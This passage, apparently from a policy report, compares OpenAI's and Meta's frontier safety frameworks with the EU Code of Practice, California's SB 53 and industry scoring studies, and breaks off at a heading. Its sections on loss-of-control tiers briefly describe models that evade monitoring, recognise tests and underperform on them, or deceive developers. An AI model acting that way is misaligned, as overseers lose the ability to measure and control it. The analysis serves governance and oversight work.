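In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Yet none of the three tiers mentions self-improvement. The firm thresholds for it are instead in OpenAI's 2025 policy. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Critical means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months.

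A provisional tier can still satisfy the Code, which expects companies to update their Frameworks. OpenAI is also in a better position than Google DeepMind was when it set exploratory misalignment thresholds without acceptance criteria. But it is unclear whether anyone can measure these tiers. Tier 2 combines expert-level work with an ability to evade monitoring, and OpenAI does not explain how to classify a model that has only one of the two. A model that matched experts but was poor at evading monitoring could be in Tier 1 or Tier 2, and the right safeguards might differ greatly between them.

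A Tier 3 model, which can evade all monitoring, can probably also recognise a test and underperform on it, so it might look like a Tier 1 model. OpenAI could have carried over a rule from the older policy that partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to use methods that overcome such underperformance or else assume a conservative upper bound.

Published results would help outsiders judge how the tiers work in practice. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the watchdog Midas Project that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

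### The comparison with Measure 1.1

OpenAI clearly drew on the Code when writing its Frontier Governance Framework. It took its definitions of cyber offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk almost verbatim from the European Commission's text, and four headings in its list of security measures closely match those in the Code's security appendix. In the table below, "public text" means the Frontier Governance Framework alone.

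| What Measure 1.1 requires | Public text | What OpenAI's document contains |
|---|---|---|
| An overview of how the company assesses and mitigates risk | Present | Sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks, safeguards, security and incidents |
| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons | Partial | Two possible trigger points; no reasons |
| Tiers for cyber offence | Present | Three tiers, although Astra has probably reached the highest |
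| Tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Partial | Three tiers; the upper two cover only chemical and biological threats |
| Tiers for loss of control | Partial | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | Not in the public text | A statement that the approach is exploratory |
| How the company uses its tiers, and why this keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable | Partial | Factors that OpenAI weighs; no tier that it treats as a limit and no method for overall risk |
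| Safeguards needed at each tier | Not in the public text | General safeguards without links to tiers |
| Forecasts of when models will pass the next tier | Not in the public text | Nothing |
| Whether and how outsiders influence decisions to proceed | Partial | Experts may advise; the role of governments in these decisions is unclear |
| Who is responsible for managing risk | Partial | The board that oversees risk; little about the other responsibilities |
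| How the company updates the Framework | Present | Who can propose changes, a yearly assessment and a public changelog |
| How the company decides that an update is final | Partial | Two boards or their committees see material updates; OpenAI does not say whose approval is decisive |

The missing forecasts are the weakest evidence of a gap between OpenAI's framework and the Code. Publishing the date when OpenAI expects its models to reach the next risk tier would give competitors clues about its plans, so the company has a reason to share that date only with the regulator.

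OpenAI's published framework leaves out the safeguards for each tier. Secrecy is a poor explanation, because OpenAI already publishes some of them in its older Preparedness Framework. For example, a model at the High cyber threshold needs specified security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI may have thought it unnecessary to repeat this. But the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent for manipulation, and for Critical models it commits OpenAI to a halt until the company has decided what the safeguards should be. Even together, the two documents do not specify what a Tier 3 model would need.

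OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. The Code requires such tests throughout a model's life. Neither of OpenAI's example triggers is a fixed point in training, such as a doubling of compute, so a model could gain a dangerous ability months before anyone had a reason to test for it. The full Framework may have a proper schedule, but OpenAI itself describes these tests as something it "may" do.

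The Code excuses a company from a six-monthly Model Report update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (which include the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could skip the scheduled update for a model that had begun to deceive its users more often but had not become more capable. However, OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

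### Models that only OpenAI uses

A Framework has to take account of models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. OpenAI applies its published process to models it has released and "in some cases internally", and it limits the internal cases to risks from models that circumvent oversight. Under that wording, an internal model could become very good at hacking without going through the cyber assessment.

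OpenAI's other documents are broader. The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents for internal use if they substantially extend what AI can do. It also provides for an assessment during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolating models during research and closely monitoring their behaviour during internal use. OpenAI's practice may therefore be closer to the Code than the May document suggests. If so, the document needs an update, because OpenAI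 promised to keep it current with its policies and procedures.

### The board in Ireland

OpenAI clearly assigns only oversight among the four risk responsibilities in the European Commission's October 2026 guide. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the company's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The public text mentions legal and compliance reviews, which could be part of the assurance role, but it names no executive who manages the risks or independently checks that work.

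A subsidiary's board can be a sensible choice because it belongs to the company that answers to the AI Office. But to benefit from the Code's presumption of compliance, OpenAI would need to assign oversight to a specific committee of the supervisory body or to a suitable independent body. OpenAI does not say who the Irish directors are or how independent they are of the parent company.

The Irish board's powers are also unclear. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on each release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff appointed by the leadership, gives advice, but the leadership can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's main board can review the decision, and the main board can reverse it. Neither document gives the Irish board that power.

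The AI Office should therefore ask whether the Irish directors see test results before a release, and what happens if they object. A board that learns of a decision only afterwards would have formal oversight but no influence over that decision. OpenAI may have answered both questions in the full Framework, and it has little reason to withhold the answers from the public.

### The argument about manipulation

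OpenAI gives two reasons for having no tiers for harmful manipulation. First, the field is young, and the company is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the risk. Second, it argues that for many of the dangers, including influence operations, safeguards around the model, such as monitoring how people use it after release, work better than tests before release.

The second argument is consistent with OpenAI's earlier position. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed persuasion because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. It wrote that many of the problems with persuasion needed systemic or societal solutions, and that it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

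There is a good case for monitoring because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, coordination and reach, none of which show up in a test of the model alone. A request for fifty versions of a political message looks the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service, but a company that watches many accounts over time has a better chance of telling them apart. METR's template also left the manipulation tier blank, so OpenAI is not alone in finding the tier hard to define.

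But Measure 4.1 of the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks, so a company cannot choose monitoring instead. For every systemic risk, the Code also requires both model evaluations and monitoring after release, along with an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. OpenAI says it currently makes such estimates for the other three risks.

A company has to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it. Monitoring the model's users can provide evidence only after release, so voters may already have seen an influence campaign by the time investigators find it.

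OpenAI's argument also depends on a narrower definition of the risk than the Code's, one that concentrates on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code's definition covers distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and targeting "high-stakes decision-makers". It also mentions long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. A model that persuaded one finance minister to make a disastrous decision would leave no network of suspicious accounts. Researchers can study this kind of persuasion before release by having volunteers talk to the model and measuring whether they change their minds.

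A company can also combine a tier with monitoring. In a hypothetical example, a model would reach the tier if a ten-minute conversation with it changed more people's voting intentions than a conversation with a professional campaigner does. The company would then have to search for coordinated accounts and limit bulk messaging. OpenAI could keep the safeguard it prefers and still have a measurable tier based on capability.

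The field's newness does not excuse the omission either. Signatories recognise in the Code's recitals that precaution is particularly important where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. OpenAI has already published exploratory tiers for loss of control despite similar uncertainty, and it could do the same here.

The public summary's strongest evidence of a shortfall concerns manipulation. The summary gives no tiers for this risk, and OpenAI wrote that it had not yet developed its approach to assessing it, so the full Framework of May 2026 probably had no adequate tiers for manipulation either.

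## Whether other kinds of document cover the same ground

OpenAI uses one public text for both the Code and a Californian law, so the two overlap. The extent of the overlap matters most to a provider that has not signed the Code and might prefer to show the AI Office something it has already written. That could be its Californian framework, a voluntary safety policy, a certificate for a management standard, or a report on the model. The AI Office would want to know which risks the document covers, where the provider sets its limits, and how much margin it leaves for error. It would also look for the provider's security measures, the people responsible, the rules for updating the document, and a commitment to report to the AI Office.

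### A framework written for California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer is one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company with revenue of $100 million and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not need a framework in California, but its model would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

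The framework only has to deal with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
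- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed.

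The developer must describe its approach to ten things:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
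5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

Most of these subjects also appear in the Code, but the Code is more specific about nearly all of them:

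| Element | What SB 53 requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risks as defined above | Harmful manipulation; cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help; other systemic risks |
| Tiers and acceptance criteria | Thresholds, in one or more tiers | Measurable tiers, at least one of them above the model's level; a justified rule for accepting risk |
| Safety margin | Nothing | An allowance for error, capability gains and failing safeguards |
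| Security | Practices that protect unreleased weights | A goal that names the kinds of attacker to keep out |
| Responsibility | Internal governance practices | Four defined responsibilities |
| Updating | A yearly review; publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | An assessment of whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company followed it |
| Reporting | A public framework; regular summaries to the state on risks from internal use | Unredacted access for the AI Office |

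The Code and the Californian definition also differ on cyberattacks that humans direct. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malware and find weak points in a hospital network, but its members direct every step, the Code's definition of cyber offence covers the attack because the model makes it easier. The Californian definition probably does not, because humans are overseeing the attack. A framework that kept strictly to the Californian definition could therefore leave out the most familiar form of AI-assisted hacking, as well as manipulation.

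SB 53 also does not require a developer to say when a risk is too high. It has to describe how it reviews its assessments before a release, but it could comply without promising to hold back any model. In the earlier virology example, the company would need a threshold and safeguards, but not the ten-point margin or a second tier at 85%.

Incident reporting differs in a similar way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the deadlines under both texts. A signatory of the Code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. In California, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. But the Californian law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside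 a test designed to provoke it. The developer must report this within 15 days even if nobody is hurt.

California requires a large developer to publish the framework itself, while the Code requires at most a summary. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for redaction allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Kodama and Chen point out that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A provider could therefore cite this penalty to the AI Office as a reason to believe the promises in its Californian framework.

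METR has shown that one document can serve both laws. The August 2025 version of its example framework drew mainly on the Code. In November it published a version that also aims to satisfy SB 53 and marks which passages come from which text. According to the notes in that version, several steps come from both, including setting thresholds, applying safeguards and reviewing them before a release. The passages from California's law include a list of the standards the developer follows and a question about whether a model's conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The November version also adds a section on reports about internal use.

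Much of the rest comes from the Code. METR interprets the Code's requirement for a "high-level description" of risk management to mean that a provider must describe how it will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which run from identifying risks to securing the model. If that is right, a provider would need to add more than a paragraph on manipulation to turn a Californian framework into a Framework. For example, it would also need to explain how it searches for other systemic risks and how it estimates the probability and severity of harm.

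In November, METR also raised its illustrative tier for automated AI research from projects that take experts eight hours to projects that take 40, and added a second cyber tier for hacking challenges that would take an expert 40 hours. Both laws would allow either version, since neither sets the number of hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like California's law but, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detailed frameworks. Developers that write one document for all these laws may therefore end up closer to the Code.

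### Meta's policy as a gap analysis

Meta, which has not signed the Code, is the best test of whether a voluntary policy can take a Framework's place. In April 2026 it replaced version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a much longer document. Comparisons made before then are out of date on Meta, including Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which sets companies' safeguards beside the Code's measures. A short gap analysis of the new version might look like this:

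| Element | What Meta's document contains | Difference from the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or likely to be especially capable in a risk area | The EU's presumption starts at 10^25 |
| Risks | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | No manipulation; radiological and nuclear risks only under study |
| Tiers and acceptance criteria | Three risk levels, with some test scores | Some scores are only examples; no clear method for overall risk |
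| Safety margin | Tests that aim for the upper limit of a model's abilities | No stated allowance for safeguards that fail |
| Security | Stricter protection of weights at higher levels | No named class of attacker |
| Responsibility | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk; oversight by the board | No senior executive who checks the risk management independently |
| Updating | At least every 12 months, covering adequacy and adherence | Very little |
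| Reporting | Public reports on models; reports on internal use to "relevant authorities" | No commitment to give the AI Office the full document |

The row on updating suggests that Meta borrowed from the Code, which it refused to sign. Meta promises an update when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, "has been materially undermined". It also uses a 12-month horizon, as the Code does. Its record-keeping is less careful, since the change log lists the first version of February 2025 and the new one, but not version 1.1 of July 2025.

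Meta's three levels are "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model reaches the high level if releasing it could substantially contribute to a "threat scenario", Meta's term for a sequence of events that could end in catastrophe. It reaches the critical level if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release.

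Under the previous version, Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model and would not release a high-risk one. It may now proceed in both cases once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. This is less strict, but Measure 4.2 of the Code also lets a company proceed once the risk is acceptable. Meta also made it easier for a model to be classed as high-risk. The old test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and few models would meet it while competitors sold something similar.

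Meta publishes more numbers than OpenAI. For cyberattacks, it starts with simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences. It gives the model ten attempts at each, and the score is the probability that at least one succeeds. If the model scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not release it in the planned form before running harder tests. These include breaking into a realistic corporate network with standard defences. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model completes one such attack from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

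The first test is sensitive enough that a model that fails six times out of seven can trigger the harder tests. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. This sensitivity gives Meta some of the protection of a safety margin, although Meta does not call it one.

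The figures for safeguards are less reassuring. Meta's example criteria for releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge are that it should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time when a user applies typical methods of attack. A model could meet this standard and still give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta may have reasons to think the remaining risk is moderate, for instance because many of the answers might be of little use to an attacker, and it says it may raise the figures when the risk is greater. But the AI Office should ask Meta how safeguards that work 40% of the time under attack reduce a high risk to a moderate one, because the document does not explain this.

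Meta's framework has no tier for manipulation because of how Meta selects risks. A harm must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A campaign that slowly changed what millions of people believe would probably fail the last condition. Meta says it handles gradual harms through processes outside the framework, but to rely on those processes in Europe, it would have to describe them to the AI Office. It might be able to build on the framework's cyber section when assessing manipulation, because that section covers large-scale scams, including the automated "grooming" of victims, and measuring a model's ability to win a victim's trust is a way of measuring persuasion.

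The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves another gap. Meta's framework also covers smaller models if they are likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous. But if Meta trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations that met none of these conditions, the framework would not cover it, although Article 55 presumably would apply. Meta could close this gap by adding a sentence that extends the framework to every model the Act covers.

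On security, Meta promises tighter access to a critical model's weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its wording for models at the high level has no such qualification, and the cost of protection is a poor reason to leave the most dangerous model exposed. The Code requires security adequate against the attackers a company has said it will keep out, although it exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

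Meta also allocates responsibility differently than the Code recommends. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments but works under the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases. If the Chief AI Officer also runs model development, as the title suggests, nobody at that level has the recommended independence. An internal governance team periodically reviews the risk practices, and Meta could present it as an independent check. As with the auditor in the earlier gap analysis, the team's value would depend on whether it can influence a release.

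The document is a credible but incomplete basis for showing compliance with Article 55. Meta could defend its governance structure as an alternative that works. It would find it much harder to defend the lack of any assessment of manipulation, unless it has shown the AI Office one elsewhere.

### What a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI. The organisation needs a policy, objectives, defined roles, a process for assessing and treating risks, internal audits, regular reviews by top management and a way to correct failures. An outside certification body examines this management system and certifies it if it meets the requirements.

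The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model. The standard requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but each organisation chooses its own. For example, two companies might use the same virology test, but one might require extra safeguards when a model scores 50% and the other only when it scores 90%. Both could obtain the certificate if they had documented their criteria, assessed their models against them and followed their own procedures. The AI Office could not tell from the certificate which limit was safe, or even that the limits differed.

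The organisation also chooses the scope of its system. A certificate for a company's customer-service product would be little evidence of how its researchers handle an unreleased model, so the AI Office would have to check the scope before relying on the certificate.

Of the Code's requirements, ISO/IEC 42001 best covers those on responsibility and updating. Its audits can show that a company actually reviews its procedures, and an outside auditor could help with the Code's fourth responsibility, assuring the board that the processes are adequate. But the standard does not list specified systemic risks, define tiers by model capability or set a safety margin for test scores. Because it applies to organisations of every kind, including those that only use AI, it could hardly set limits for specific model capabilities, such as those in virology.

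The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides even less proof, because NIST issues no certificate for it. It's voluntary guidance from 2023, organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST expressly leaves each organisation that uses it to decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST's material can still help a company write a better document. The Code requires a method of judging overall risk but does not supply one, and METR cites the playbook that accompanies NIST's framework as one source. The playbook suggests multiplying a risk's impact by its likelihood. By this method, a 10% chance of an accident that kills ten people and a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 both come to one expected death. The two risks can then be compared, but someone still has to decide whether one expected death is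 acceptable and whether the larger disaster deserves extra weight.

For adversarial testing, METR's template also draws on NIST's more specialised guidance on the misuse of powerful models. For security, it draws on a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades protection by the attackers it can stop. A company can use such material to fill in parts of a Framework. SB 53 treats standards similarly, since a developer must explain how it incorporates them into its framework and cannot use them as a substitute for one.

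### What a report on one model can prove

A system card, also called a model card, covers a single model, as the Code's Model Report does. A provider might argue that a thorough report is better evidence than a general procedure because the report records what the company did.

Developers treat frameworks and reports on individual models as complementary. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its framework sets the standards and its reports on individual models "will show how we are meeting them". The two are also complementary under the Californian law, which requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and allows it to do so in a system card. Without the framework, a reader could not tell whether the developer had carried out the tests it was supposed to.

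The main weakness of a report on its own is that the company writes it after seeing the results. Suppose a model scores 68% on a virology test and the company reports that this is "below our level of concern". That is informative if the company set the level at 70% a year earlier, but if it set the level last week, it could have chosen it to fit the score. A dated framework is the simplest way to show when the company set the level.

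Reports on released models also don't cover models that the company never releases. Meta, for instance, promises to publish a report for each closed or open release of a frontier model, but it covers internal use in separate reports to the authorities. A model used only internally, for example to help write its successor's code, might never have a system card.

Even a company with only one model would have trouble relying on a report from the day of release. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and risk assessment must continue throughout. The company would therefore have to explain how it tested the model during training and what it will do if users later discover a dangerous ability. Adding those procedures, and the people responsible for them, would turn the report into something close to a framework for one model.

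A report is still the best evidence for some of the duties in Article 55. The Article requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing, and a report can contain that record and show whether the tests were any good. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators under the Code should have, as appropriate, access to model versions with few safeguards, information such as earlier results, enough computing power and staff, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. If a system card shows that outside testers had four days with a fully filtered model, a well-written framework cannot make up for such weak testing.

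Meta promises unusually detailed reports that will cover the time and resources spent on testing, comparisons with similar models, undesirable behaviour that training encouraged, and known problems that could make the tests a poor guide to real use. A series of such reports could also show whether a company applies its limits consistently, particularly if one describes a model it delayed. The reports would support an argument that the company complies by alternative means, but it would still have to state its limits in advance somewhere.

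### Equivalent contents and equivalent results

These comparisons have mostly covered whether two documents have the same *contents*, such as tiers, a margin and a named person in charge. A provider could instead argue that its approach has the same *results*, meaning that the risk from its models ends up at least as low as it would under the Code. A document can have the required contents without achieving those results. METR wrote its template to include what both laws require, yet stated that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and a company could adopt every heading but fill in limits that are far too high. A company might also achieve the results without the same contents, for example if it had no numbered tiers but kept all its models tightly guarded and unavailable to the public until outside experts agreed they were safe.

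Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to including everything listed in Measure 1.1 in their Frameworks, and good results do not excuse a missing item. SB 53 is also mainly about contents. The developer must describe ten subjects and keep its promises, but the law does not cap the risk. The test for accepting a substitute under SB 53 is also a comparison of requirements. California may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. SB 53 has no such provision for European rules, so a signatory's Framework does not exempt it from the Californian duty.

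The European texts seem to require results from a provider outside the Code. The duties in Article 55 concern what a provider does about risk, and "alternative adequate means" are means of complying with those duties. According to the introduction to the Code's safety chapter, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter "specifies *a* way of complying" (emphasis added), which leaves room for others. The Code's recital on alternative means likewise refers to equal or superior safety or security "outcomes". The Commission does suggest a gap analysis, which compares measures, but only as one example of how a provider can explain its compliance.

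Nobody can observe the results that matter most. Suppose one company's models have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and another's have a 0.1% chance. After two years, the first company has a 96% chance of having caused no catastrophe and the second a 99.8% chance, so the AI Office would learn almost nothing from seeing that neither had caused one. It has to judge the results indirectly, by looking at how each company finds risks, what limits it sets and whether its safeguards survive an attack.

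Some contents are necessary in practice even though Article 55 does not list them. A Californian framework that does not cover manipulation would fall short, because a provider can hardly argue that it has mitigated a risk it never assessed. The provider also needs to explain how much risk it accepts and how it allows for mistakes, because otherwise the AI Office cannot tell whether a result was safe or just lucky. The provider has more freedom over the form these contents take, as with the expert panel and the outside auditor in the earlier gap analysis. A forecast of when the next model will reach a higher tier is useful for planning, but a company that already protects every model to the highest tier's standard would have a good case for leaving it out.

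Judging by results can also count against a provider whose document has the right contents. Meta's example criterion for biological questions is measurable, published and set before release, which is more than most developers offer. These qualities don't establish whether a model that answers unsafely in up to 60% of attacked cases poses an acceptable risk, which Article 55 requires Meta to determine.

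## Studies comparing company frameworks with the Code

OpenAI's and Meta's documents each lack things the Code requires, and studies of many developers show that most of these gaps are common. The researchers used public documents, mostly voluntary safety policies, and did not see the Frameworks that signatories give the AI Office.

The simplest way to compare the frameworks is to count how many contain a given element. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records what the published policies have in common without scoring their quality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives totals for twelve policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some mechanism for accountability. The Code's central idea, a threshold with a rule for holding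 a model back, therefore has wide precedent in the industry, although these counts do not distinguish precise thresholds from vague ones.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each company's framework promises. They did the work at SaferAI, with Campos and Papadatos among the co-authors. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They left out model cards and research papers, reasoning that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a model card may only record something the company did once.

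The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are published, so readers can check the basis for each one.

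The scores are low, partly because the benchmark is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. Anthropic leads with 34%, OpenAI has 33%, the median is 18% and Cohere comes last with 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

The criteria resemble parts of the Code, but Stelling and colleagues left a proper mapping to future work. Matching the closest ones gives a rough idea of where the industry already does what the Code requires:

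| What the Code requires | Closest result among the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| A decision on whether to go ahead with a model (Measure 4.2) | Nine score 50% or more for defining how they make such decisions |
| Protection of the model weights (Commitment 6) | Copying the best provisions would give 74% |
| Safeguards against misuse (Commitment 5) | Copying the best provisions would give 40% |
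| Scenarios of how a risk could cause harm (Measure 2.2) | Meta scores 41% and xAI 31% on modelling risks; the others score 4% to 29% |
| Criteria for accepting risk (Measure 4.1) | All score below 25% for defining how much risk they tolerate |
| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour (Measure 3.2) | Eight score 0% and four score 10% on finding unknown risks |
| A senior executive who checks the risk management (Measure 8.1) | Nine score 0% for having an executive risk officer; Anthropic scores 75% |
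| Assurance for the board (Measure 8.1) | Seven score 0% on internal audit; Microsoft leads with 50% |
| A healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3) | Nine score 10% or less |

The frameworks score especially low on safeguards against loss of control. The median score is 6%, because most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do rather than concrete measures.

The researchers suggest two different explanations for the gaps. On governance, good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them, since copying the best provisions would bring a company to 75%, while the median is only 20%. On analysing risk and deciding how much is acceptable, even the best provisions together reach only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods. If this is right, a signatory has little excuse for lacking an executive who checks its risk management, a role banks have long had, but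 more excuse for having crude risk tiers.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best-scoring company is outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For example, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, has the only dedicated risk committee at management level. The leading developers could copy such provisions, but a company with less capable models can make ambitious promises more easily because it may never have to keep them.

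The main limitation is that the study scores whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company that set a clear threshold far too high would still do well on that criterion. Small differences in the totals also mean little. For governance, the paper's tables give G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, but its discussion gives them 42% and 39%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

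### The Future of Life Institute's tables and grades

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute set five developers' policies beside measures from the Code, using SaferAI's categories. The comparison covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. The tables summarise and quote the policies but do not score how well each one matches the Code.

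Meta's policy matched the Code best on scenarios and risk modelling, because it listed the scenarios behind its thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that they model threats, but none of their policies specified the methods or included the finished threat models. xAI had worked with outside experts to identify five critical steps in making chemical or biological weapons, at which its AI models should not give detailed help, but it had not combined the steps into scenarios.

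The table also records companies' reasons for leaving a risk out, which a score would not show. Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. In May 2026, OpenAI made a similar argument about manipulation.

Another table, Future of Life Institute (2025), compares eight individual models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, with the Code's rules on independent evaluators. It is more useful for judging Model Reports than Frameworks, and it goes out of date faster because each new model needs a new entry.

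The Future of Life Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' safety practices fell short of the Code and other emerging standards. Its reviewers said companies still lacked four basic things: independent oversight, transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds, and clearly defined triggers for safeguards.

The latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks:

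| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The institute told reviewers to apply their own judgement, so these grades do not measure compliance with the Code. It gave them a summary of the relevant parts of the Code and of three American state laws, but only as background. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what OpenAI would have to add to get a B.

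The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It could not tell, for instance, which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

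Mistral is at the bottom of the table with an F, which reflects only that the public has not seen its safety framework. The institute urges it to publish a full one, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six developers that promised a framework at Seoul and had not published one. The company has signed the Code, so if any of its models carries systemic risk, the AI Office should have Mistral's Framework, which could be excellent or terrible.

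Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also published no framework but received a slightly better grade. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It says the same of DeepSeek, which received an F, so the difference must come from other evidence or from the reviewers' judgement.

### Comparing thresholds and biological tests

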